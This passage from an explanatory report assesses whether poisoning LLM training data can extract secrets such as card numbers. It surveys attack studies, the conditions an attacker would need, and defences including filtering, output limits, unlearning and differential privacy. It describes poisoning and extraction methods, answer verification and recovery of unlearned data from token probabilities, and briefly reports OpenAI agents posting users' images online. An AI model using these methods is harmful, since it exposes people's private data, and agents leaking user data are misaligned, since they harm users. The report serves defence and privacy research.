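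*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports much lower rates for the supplier's attack than the original study did. On Finance Alpaca, which both studies used, the attack recovered only 1.04 to 5.74 per cent of the queries. That test used about 20,000 outputs, while the original researchers collected 2,000 for each opening word, or up to 600,000 in total, which probably explains part of the gap. In the later study's main tests, 100 poisoned records always extracted more near-verbatim questions than the supplier's attack, but this may not hold when that attack uses as many outputs as in the original study.

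### Which attacks expose an unknown secret

To answer the question about poisoning and secrets, an attack must use poisoned data alone and reveal training data that the attacker doesn't already have:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What leaks | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaraman and colleagues | 0.005% of fine-tuning data | Email IDs, passwords and logins | Yes, for repeated secrets |
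| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | About 2% of fine-tuning data | Other people's questions | Partly: it did not test exact secrets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | The current prompt | No |
| Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues | Up to 2% of fine-tuning data | Text the attacker supplied | No |
| *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* | The pretrained model | Customers' queries | No: it needs more than data |
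| Feng and Tramèr | The pretrained model | Individual training examples | No: it needs more than data |
| Wen and colleagues | The pretrained model | Whether a known record was used | No |

The Smart Reply experiment is the best evidence that steering can expose real secrets, but it used small, old models and secrets that occurred several times. The crowdsourcing study used much more capable models and trained them for only three passes, but did not test whether they would reproduce an unpredictable string exactly, and neither study included card numbers.

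## What an attacker would need outside the laboratory

Researchers who test poisoning plant the secret themselves, decide when the model trains on it, and usually query the model soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to hope that the training data contains a real secret, and that enough poisoned text gets past the developer's filters and enters training at a useful point. The attacker must then imitate the text that precedes the secret, query the model while it can still reproduce the secret, and tell right answers from wrong ones.

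### Secrets in training data

Card numbers get into training data. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found pictures and screenshots of credit card numbers with full names and security codes. They give no count, but each card in the sample suggests about a thousand in the whole dataset.

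These cards were in images, so a text-only model would not be trained on them. An automatic tool also flagged about 1,800 financial identifiers in the captions, but many of its detections were false, including some random digits that it labelled as account numbers.

There is less evidence about card numbers in text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 70.2 million phone numbers in RedPajama, a public text dataset, but the only other personal data it searched for were email addresses and IP addresses. The personal-data filter for *Dolma* (2024), a public dataset of three trillion tokens, targets the same three types. The filter also drops pages with six or more matches, because they are more likely to expose other personal data. This removed only 0.001 per cent of the documents from Dolma's web crawl. Most card numbers would probably pass through such a filter. According to *Natural Identifiers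 for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026), Dolma still contains tens of thousands of structured random strings after cleaning.

The largest count of secrets comes from *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026). It describes a scan by Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials and so has a commercial interest in the result. The company searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and found 221,303 different working credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 6,003 datasets, or about one per 34 gigabytes. It tested whether the credentials still worked, so false detections are less of a problem than in the CommonPool audit. But it did not count card numbers, and many of the credentials seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects.

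An attacker also has little reason to poison a model to get secrets from a public dataset, because anyone can download the dataset and search it, as Truffle Security did. Poisoning is worthwhile only if the attacker cannot read the data, as with a company's emails or a developer's private chat logs. Audits of public datasets still indicate what people accidentally leave in unchecked text.

Chat logs are a plausible source of private card numbers. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. It excludes business and API customers by default, and takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Under Anthropic's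 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users of the Free, Pro and Max plans can choose whether their conversations are used to train Claude. The updates do not apply to commercial customers.

Ayrey describes a case in which somebody pasted code into a chatbot, including a working key to a Brazilian lending company's cloud account. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and the key appeared about 18 times in other people's copies of that collection. A card number could spread the same way, and the extra copies would make a model more likely to memorise it.

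### Getting enough poison past the filters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the best evidence on how much poison an attacker needs in pretraining. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The poison was designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

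Earlier work had measured poison as a share of the data. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data to make models repeat their prompts, which would mean a billion tokens in a dataset of a trillion. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset offers little protection. The 250-document study also found this pattern in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples needed to make Llama 3.1 8B obey harmful requests after a trigger barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

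However, 250 documents may not be enough to extract a card number. Every poisoned document in the study demonstrated the whole behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger. An extraction attack must make the model reveal a string that appears in none of the attacker's documents and perhaps only once in the data. The researchers also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Panda and colleagues needed only 50 poisons, but usually placed them shortly before the secret.

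Placing a few hundred documents on the web is not difficult. A set of 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each is about as long as three or four novels. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text in the copies that developers use for training. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could poison just under 0.3 per cent of that data through Wikipedia alone. An attacker who needed only a few hundred documents could make far fewer edits, which would attract less attention.

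The poison must also survive the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues expect poison in ordinary English to pass most of them, but think that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish. They did not test this. If they are right, neural phishing, whose poison consists of ordinary sentences, should be harder to filter out than the data-only attack by Al Mamun and colleagues, whose poison begins with a computer-generated string of tokens that may well look like nonsense. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the best filter missed most of the poison and had an F1 score, which combines missed poison and false alarms, of 0.378 out of 1.

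A filter that removes card numbers from training data would remove the invented numbers in an attacker's poison along with the victim's.

### Getting the timing right

Neural phishing has worked only when the poison came before the secret, which an attacker can't normally arrange.

If an attack needs at least 35 of its 50 poisons to come before the secret, the chance of that in one pass over shuffled data is 31 per cent. The number of poisons before the secret is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and 16 of those 51 possibilities are high enough. This assumes that the poisons work equally well however far apart they are, which favours the attacker.

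If the poison is in the pretraining data and the secret is in later fine-tuning data, the model trains on the poison first, as the attack requires. But the effect of the poison must then last through all the training in between. Neural phishing has worked after a long gap between the poison and the secret only when the poison contained the exact text that precedes the secret. An attacker who publishes poison on the web months before a company fine-tunes its model is unlikely to know that text.

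A company that updates its model regularly could also happen to train on the poison before the secret, which is the order the attacker needs. If the travel agency starts each month's fine-tuning from the previous month's model, poison from March will precede a card number from April. If it instead restarts from the original model and shuffles all its data, the order is random.

Order also matters less if the developer makes several passes over the data, as in the experiments by Al Mamun and colleagues.

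### Knowing the text before the secret

An outsider can learn the wording of a standard form by filling it in, but cannot learn the wording of a private email that way. Panda and colleagues list employees among the possible attackers, and an employee could look up the company's templates. But an employee who can already read the bookings does not need to extract them from a model.

An attacker who only wants to steer the model may not need to know the exact format of the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' prompt-repeating experiment, the attacker didn't know which markers the finished chatbot would use to separate the user's words from its own. The attacker imitated the formats of five other chatbots in the poisoned data, and the attack still worked on models with more than a billion parameters.

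Getting the model to recall a secret is harder, because both neural phishing and the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues relied on prompts that closely followed the original wording. If the secret follows an unusual sentence in a private email, neither result shows that an attacker could extract it without knowing something close to that sentence.

Asking by topic, as in the crowdsourcing attack, avoids this problem, but that study did not test it on exact numbers.

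### Whether the model still holds the secret

Training after pretraining could weaken both the poison's effect and the model's memory of the secret. In the 250-document study, the researchers also poisoned models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this behaviour slowly weakened during at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. They did not test whether any of their pretraining attacks would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

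Zhang and colleagues found that three of their four attacks, including the one that repeated prompts, still had a measurable effect after the models had been turned into chatbots. The fourth, which tried to make models obey harmful requests, did not. They did not use any of these attacks to measure whether a model still remembered a particular number.

Some memorised text survives until release. Hong and colleagues note that earlier researchers extracted training data, including personal information, from ChatGPT. That is encouraging for an attacker who would accept any secret, but much less so for one who wants a particular number that appeared once, early in pretraining. In Panda and colleagues' test with a single secret, the success rate fell to zero after 1,000 training steps on clean data.

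A secret in a company's fine-tuning data is more likely to stay memorised, because fine-tuning is often the last training the model gets before the company uses it.

### Querying the model and checking the answers

The attacker also needs access to the finished model. A travel agency might put its model in a public chatbot, or let only its own staff use it. A public chatbot usually returns text without probabilities, which rules out attacks that rank every candidate number. Neural phishing and the crowdsourcing attack need only text. The crowdsourcing attackers collected about 40,000 outputs, which would take about 11 hours at one per second. Limits on each user's messages could make this much slower. Some chatbots may also refuse to give out card numbers, and Panda and colleagues did not study ways around such refusals.

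The attacker must then work out which answers are real. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 100 answers are correct card numbers and the other 90 are wrong. All the correct numbers pass the Luhn check, along with about a tenth of the wrong ones:

- correct numbers that pass: 10
- wrong numbers that pass: 90 × 0.1 = 9
- share of passing numbers that are correct: 10 / 19, or about 53 per cent

If an answer passes the check, the attacker's confidence in it therefore rises from 10 to 53 per cent with no extra effort, assuming that wrong answers behave like random digits. The attacker can also discard any number that appeared in the poisoned data.

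Access keys are easier to verify than card numbers. Truffle Security could check each key by contacting the service that issued it. An attacker would normally have to attempt a payment to find out whether a card still works, and the attempt could alert the bank. Many online shops also ask for the expiry date and security code, so the number alone may not be enough to buy anything.

### How the conditions combine

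The success rates in the experiments assume that the secret is in the data and that the poison arrives at the right time. Outside the laboratory, the attacker has to multiply them by the chance that this is so. For illustration, take an extraction rate of 10 per cent, from the low end of Panda and colleagues' results, and invent the other two figures:

0.10 (extraction rate) × 0.20 (the record is in the data) × 0.30 (the order is right) = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent

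This is the chance of extracting one chosen person's number. It would be even lower if the model might forget the secret before release or the attacker might not get access. If the attacker knew that the record was in the data, that alone would raise the chance to 3 per cent.

Such a low success rate also makes the Luhn check less useful. If an attacker tried this on 1,000 unrelated people and got a number each time, about 6 numbers would be right and 994 wrong. About 99 of the wrong ones would pass the check, so only about one in 18 passing numbers would be right.

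An attacker who doesn't care whose card it is has better odds. If 1,000 customers each had a 0.6 per cent chance of losing their number, the attacker would get about six numbers on average. But the customers' risks are linked. If all their records are in the same dataset, the model has access to either all of them or none, so the most likely result may be no numbers, with a small chance of a large leak. Panda and colleagues tested at most ten different secrets at once, so the rate for 1,000 could also be different.

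### Company fine-tuning, federated learning and frontier pretraining

How hard these conditions are to meet depends on where the training takes place:

| | Company fine-tuning | Federated learning | Frontier pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private card numbers in the data | Likely if it includes customers' messages | Possible if participants hold such records | Rare, and often public already |
| Way in for the poison | Messages to the company, or an employee | Joining as a participant | Web pages and public datasets |
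| Timing | Random if the company shuffles the data | The attacker can add poison in many rounds | Random, with months of training to follow |
| Access to the model | Depends on the company | Usually after each round | Public, but mostly text only |

Fine-tuning by companies is the most worrying case because it most closely resembles the experiments that extracted numbers. The datasets are small enough for a few dozen poisoned examples to have an effect, and the data is private and may well contain card numbers. An outsider may be able to add text by writing to the company. The attacker's main obstacles are learning that the company trains on such messages and getting access to the model afterwards.

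In federated learning, a participant can often query the shared model between rounds instead of waiting for its release, so the model has less time to forget a secret. But the attacker can't choose when the participant who holds the secret takes part. The server also weights each participant's changes by how much data they have. With ten equal participants, as in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's changes have a weight of 10 per cent, which falls to 0.1 per cent with 1,000 in each round. An attacker who controls their own training program could send larger changes to compensate, but one who can only contribute data could not.

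When attacking the pretraining of the most advanced models, getting poison into the data is probably the easiest part. Extracting a secret is much harder, because the secret must stay memorised through a huge amount of further training and the attacker rarely knows what text came before it. Later training on users' chats is a more promising target, because it uses private data and gives the attacker a way to submit poison. It is unclear how many chats remain after developers select and clean the data.

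### Real incidents

None of the poisoning studies above documents a real case in which someone used poisoned training data to extract a secret from a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Victims of card fraud often don't know how the thief got the number, and a company would have little reason to suspect its language model.

Users' private data has leaked from AI companies in other ways. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that OpenAI's agents posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users on the internet. Nobody had to extract these images from a model's weights.

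Criminals may also have little reason to try poisoning while easier methods work. Truffle Security found its 221,303 credentials by searching files that anyone could download, without training or querying a model.

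## Which defences stop poisoning from increasing leaks

Poisoning can strengthen a model's memory of a secret, make the secret stand out from the alternatives, or make the model more likely to repeat it. But poisoning cannot put the secret into the training data, so deleting card numbers before training works in the same way against every kind of poison. The other defences leave the secret in the training data and are meant to stop the model from storing it, or the attacker from reaching or recognising it.

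### Removing card numbers before training

Programs can find card numbers more easily than most personal data because they have a fixed format. A company can replace each number with a placeholder, and a model trained on the result can still learn how customers write about payments. A travel agency's chatbot doesn't need the real digits, so replacing them barely reduces the quality of its answers. Other personal data is harder to do without. Borkar and colleagues note that some uses, such as health care, may require it.

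The filter should delete every sixteen-digit string, whether or not its check digit is valid. If Maria Lind mistyped one digit of her card number, a filter that required a valid check digit would usually leave the number in the data, and an attacker who extracted it would have only sixteen possible corrections to try. The broader filter will also delete some order numbers and tracking codes.

Filters also miss numbers that aren't written as one run of digits. A customer may split a number between two messages, write part of it in words, or send a photograph that the company later converts to text. Passwords are much harder to find because they have no fixed format. The poisoning experiments left the planted numbers in the training data, so they did not measure how many a filter would catch.

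If an agency's emails contain 10,000 card numbers and the filter catches 99 per cent, 100 remain. Those 100 may be somewhat less likely to leak than before filtering. When Borkar and colleagues compared models trained on different numbers of email addresses, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses in both training sets in 41 of 45 comparisons.

Deleting only the data that a model has already revealed is less effective. Borkar and colleagues gave a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL 25,000 prompts, deleted from the training data every email address it revealed, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds of deletion and fine-tuning before the same prompts revealed no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new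 addresses, so chance differences between training runs do not explain this.

The original model had already assigned unusually high probability to the newly exposed addresses. Greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, so deleting one memorised address may let the next most likely one take its place. A company that deletes a customer's card number after a complaint should therefore test the retrained model for other customers' numbers too.

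### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated text, which makes a model less likely to memorise a secret that occurs many times. It should also help against neural phishing, which Panda and colleagues found succeeded more often when the secret appeared twice in the training data.

A program that removes duplicates from the training data has to compare short passages as well as whole documents. If nine emails in a thread quote the same card number but differ elsewhere, a program that looks only for identical documents will keep all nine.

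Deduplication is less useful against the poison itself. In most of their experiments, Panda and colleagues inserted many copies of the same poison, which deduplication would have reduced to one. But they also tested varied poisons, and concluded that an attacker can easily make them different enough to avoid removal. Deduplication also can't protect a secret that occurs only once, and poisoned models revealed such secrets too. It is still worth doing because it takes few resources and because having fewer copies makes differential privacy more effective.

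### Screening contributed data

A company can try to remove the poison instead of the secret. Tramèr and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to detect and discard examples that look unlike the rest of the data. They did not try to hide their own poison from this method. The poison consisted of up to 64 copies of one passage, so a simple search for repeated text would probably have found it.

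The poison in neural phishing and the crowdsourcing attack is harder to spot because it reads like ordinary text. A stricter filter would catch more poison but also discard more genuine text, especially rare text, which often contains knowledge missing from the rest of the training data.

Limiting how much text each contributor can add would help against an attacker with one account, but less against one who opens hundreds. A company also can't screen the pretraining data of a model it downloaded, and any poison in that data has already affected the weights when fine-tuning begins.

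Testing the finished model's general ability is unlikely to reveal the attack. Al Mamun and colleagues ran their models on six standard tests of reasoning and common sense. Data-only poisoning changed the average score of Llama 2 13B from 64.0 to 62.5 per cent, and that of GPT-2 Small from 38.5 to 39.8 per cent. A company would not notice changes this small without a clean copy of the model to compare against.

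### Limiting what the service returns

Withholding token probabilities stops an attacker from ranking candidate secrets directly, which is the method Tramèr and colleagues used. An attacker who sees only text would have to estimate the probabilities by counting outputs, which could take millions of queries. The company loses little by withholding them, although some developers use them to judge how confident a model is.

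It does not help if the model writes the secret itself, as in neural phishing and Al Mamun and colleagues' data-only attack.

A filter on the model's output can block these direct leaks by removing anything that looks like a card number. The number remains in the model's weights, so it may still get out in a form that the filter does not recognise, such as digits written as words. The filter also prevents the chatbot from repeating a number that the customer has just typed, a restriction most companies would probably accept.

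The filter should block all numbers that look like card numbers, not just those on a list of customers' real ones. If the filter used such a list, an attacker could ask the chatbot to repeat candidate numbers and learn which were real by seeing which ones it blocked.

Filtering the model's outputs and withholding its probabilities work best together, because each protects against attacks that the other does not. Neither works if the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter and see its probabilities.

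### Unlearning

If a company discovers after training that its data contained card numbers, the most reliable remedy is to delete them and train again, but this is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never seen the unwanted data. It is meant to remove the memorised data, but many methods seem only to make that data harder to extract.

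Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the authors. The methods seemed to work well on ordinary questions. The best scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure of how closely the model's answers matched those of a model that had never learned the facts.

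The researchers then had a second language model rewrite the 40 questions about the two authors in eight ways, such as asking the tested model to play a role or complete a sentence, and try again when an attempt failed. A third model judged how much of the right answer each response revealed. After unlearning, responses counted as leaks in 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of tests, depending on the method, compared with 87.5 per cent before. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between appearing to forget information and resisting its recovery.

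The method with the 84.3 per cent figure had also scored worst on ordinary questions, at 0.765. The threshold for counting an answer as a leak was low, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a human checker agreed with the automatic verdict in only seven of ten cases. Some of the answers may also be guesses. In Gupta and colleagues' main example, the model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. Testing a model not trained on any information about the two authors would have shown how often guessing succeeds.

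*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that both ordinary tests of unlearned models and attacks on them can mislead, and proposes that testers inject as little information into the model as possible. This advice applies to prompts that ask a model to complete a sentence, because the sentence may supply part of the answer.

The results also depend on the language of the questions. When Gupta and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages without otherwise rewriting them, only 2.95 per cent of the answers counted as leaks, though they used a different measure. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which studied one other method, found that changing the language could change whether unlearning appeared to have worked.

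Card numbers can't be guessed from a name, so *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the details of 400 invented people, including Canadian postcodes and nine-digit social insurance numbers. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details.

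Several of these methods reverse ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted text. This can push the correct digit's probability so low that it reveals the digit. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the correct digit, 7, from 0.99 to 0.0001, and the other nine digits share the rest. Someone who can see all ten probabilities can then find the correct digit by picking the one with the lowest probability.

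After one method was applied, the 7-billion-parameter model produced nonsense when asked for the postcodes, which appeared to have been completely erased. Hu and colleagues still recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcode data by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position. The test covered only five people, with four questions about each. With 20 answers, the share of whole postcodes recovered would be a multiple of 5 per cent, so the figure is probably the share of correct characters. The same technique revealed nothing about postcodes or insurance numbers in a model that had never been trained on them, which rules out guessing.

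Another method taught the model to refuse. When Hu and colleagues made it choose the most likely digits instead of refusing, it got about three of the nine digits in an insurance number wrong on average, down from about five, which is a serious leak but not full recovery. The methods that best resisted recovery often damaged the model's general ability.

An attacker who sees only text cannot use the token probabilities in this way, so unlearning offers more protection than Hu and colleagues' results suggest if the company also withholds those probabilities. None of these unlearning tests involved poisoned data. A company that needs to be sure a number is gone should still retrain the model without that number.

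### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that D contains one extra record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

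and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller value gives more protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that exceed it, and developers normally set it so low that the calculations below can ignore it.

Suppose the extra record is Maria's email, which contains her card number, and the outcome is that the attacker names that number. If the email were not in the training data, the attacker could only guess, even with poisoning. The inequality means that including the email can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most e^ε.

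The guarantee holds for every D, including one full of poison. Both training sets contain the attacker's text, so the comparison concerns only what Maria's email adds. The limit is the same whether the attacker adds 50 poisoned examples or 50,000. Tramèr and colleagues accept that differential privacy protects a user's data even in a poisoned dataset.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the training program adjusts the model's weights. Normally, the program works out how each example in a batch would change the weights and applies the average. With differential privacy, it first shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. Clipping stops a single record from having the unusually large effect that poisoning is meant to give it. The noise hides much of the effect that remains.

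Fine-tuning with differential privacy also protects against poison that was already in the pretrained model, because the starting weights do not depend on Maria's email. It does not protect secrets that the model memorised in earlier training without differential privacy.

### What epsilon means for a card number

e^ε is about 7.4 when ε is 2 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. If someone thought Maria's email was as likely to be in the training data as not, an ε of 10 would allow the model to shift those odds from even to about 22,000 to 1. That is almost no protection against an attacker who wants to know whether a particular record was there.

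An unknown card number is better protected, because the attacker starts from much longer odds. The table gives the highest chance that the guarantee allows of naming the right number in one guess:

| Possible numbers | Blind guess | ε = 2, one copy | ε = 10, one copy | ε = 10, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (12 unknown digits) | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 135 billion | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 2,060 |
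| 10 million (issuer known) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 454 | No limit |
| 100,000 (receipt found) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 13,500 | 22% | No limit |

The last column shows that repetition weakens the guarantee, which covers one record at a time. If k records contain the secret, removing them all can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^(kε), and δ grows too. At an ε of 2, a number quoted in nine separate emails has a limit of e^18, or about 66 million, which is too high to protect against an attacker who knows the issuer. A company can avoid this by treating everything about one customer as a single record, but it then needs more noise for the same ε.

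These figures are maximums, and the real risk may be far lower. But poison can move the risk closer to the maximum, so a large ε that seems safe in ordinary tests may not be safe under attack. Feng and Tramèr found that attacks through their corrupted pretrained models came close to the theoretical maximum.

### The cost in quality

The noise that protects individual records also makes it harder for the model to learn anything rare, which can reduce its quality. Google released VaultGemma in 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, and its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. Google judged its performance comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

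VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than to each person. Google warns that the model may still learn a fact that occurs in many sequences. A card number in one email would be well protected, but one copied across hundreds of web pages might not be.

A company can use differential privacy without training a model from scratch, by starting from a strong public model and applying it only when fine-tuning on the company's own emails. The model keeps most of what it learned from public text, and the noise added by differential privacy mainly affects what it learns from the emails.

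### Does loss probing get past differential privacy?

Al Mamun and colleagues confirm that differential privacy stopped their poisoned model from writing the secret. But they also claim to have recovered it by another method, which they call direct loss region probing. The attacker gives the model a list of candidate numbers, and for each one compares its loss with the average loss on slightly altered versions:

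score = (average loss on altered versions − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate

A memorised number should have a much lower loss than its neighbours, and therefore a high score. The attacker needs to see the model's probabilities but doesn't need the model to write the number.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with one made-up social security number, using the version of their attack in which the attacker also controls the training loss. They varied the noise and recorded where the true number ranked:

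| Noise level | ε | Loss on new text | Rank of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The secret ranked first only at the two lowest noise levels. Al Mamun and colleagues list ε as infinite for both, which means there was no formal limit on leakage. Training still used clipping and a little noise, but those alone are not differential privacy in any useful sense. At an ε of 100 or 500, the formal limit is also far too high to give meaningful protection.

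Only the first row tests a guarantee that anyone might rely on, and it shows no sign of a leak. The secret's score was −0.049, meaning that the model gave the true number a slightly lower probability than its neighbours. That score was 0.67 standard deviations below the decoys' average. If the decoys' scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of them would have been higher. The secret could then have reached the top 100 only on a list of about 130 candidates or fewer, where most numbers would be in the top 100 anyway.

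If the list had instead contained all one billion nine-digit numbers, an ε of 10 would have limited the secret's chance of ranking in the top 100 to about 0.2 per cent.

Differential privacy limits a record's influence on the shape of the loss surface as well as on the weights, because the loss surface is calculated from the weights. Al Mamun and colleagues are mistaken in arguing that it limits only the influence on the weights. The limit holds however an attacker queries the model, although an attack can reveal that a developer chose too large an ε or calculated it wrongly.

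Their concern about quality is better founded. At an ε of 10, the loss on new text was 4.81, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.8 per cent. At the lowest noise level, that probability was 49 per cent. A company would not use the first model, and might be tempted to reduce the noise until it had a good model with no real privacy guarantee. But this was one small model, and developers have done considerably better with VaultGemma at a much lower ε. Very large batches dilute the noise, because the program adds it to each batch as a whole.

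Even with almost no noise, greedy decoding never produced the secret, whereas the same kind of attack without clipping had raised the secret's probability to 0.92. Clipping alone seems to have weakened the attack, but it gives no guarantee, and probing still found the secret.

### Auditing for leaks under poisoning

A privacy audit measures how much a model leaks, usually by planting canaries in the training data and trying to extract them. An audit that doesn't include poisoning can greatly understate what an attacker could achieve. For example, Al Mamun and colleagues' unpoisoned Llama models would have passed such an audit, although data-only poisoning exposed nearly all the planted secrets.

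In Tramèr and colleagues' attack, poisoning helped most on the records that were hardest to detect without it. An audit that leaves out poisoning therefore underestimates the risk most for the people who seem safest.

The inequality for differential privacy can be used to quantify the difference. If an attack correctly flags a share t of the training records and wrongly flags a share f of other records, then ε must be at least ln(t / f), ignoring δ. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment on pictures, t was 7 per cent without poison and 59 per cent with it, and f was 0.1 per cent in both cases. An audit would therefore have given a lower bound for ε of 4.2 without poison and 6.4 with it. The model had no differential privacy, so its true ε had no upper limit, and both audits would have understated it.

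Some audits of differential privacy already use poison, but they measure how much the poisoned records themselves leak. This is a good way to look for errors in the guarantee. To estimate the risk to Maria's email, an auditor should instead plant an ordinary canary in a similar email and aim separate poison at it. The auditor should do this on a copy of the model, because poison could make the released model leak real secrets. The main drawback is the extra training this copy requires.

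The audit must also cover secrets from every training stage, not just the newest data, because of the assisted memorisation that Borkar and colleagues found.
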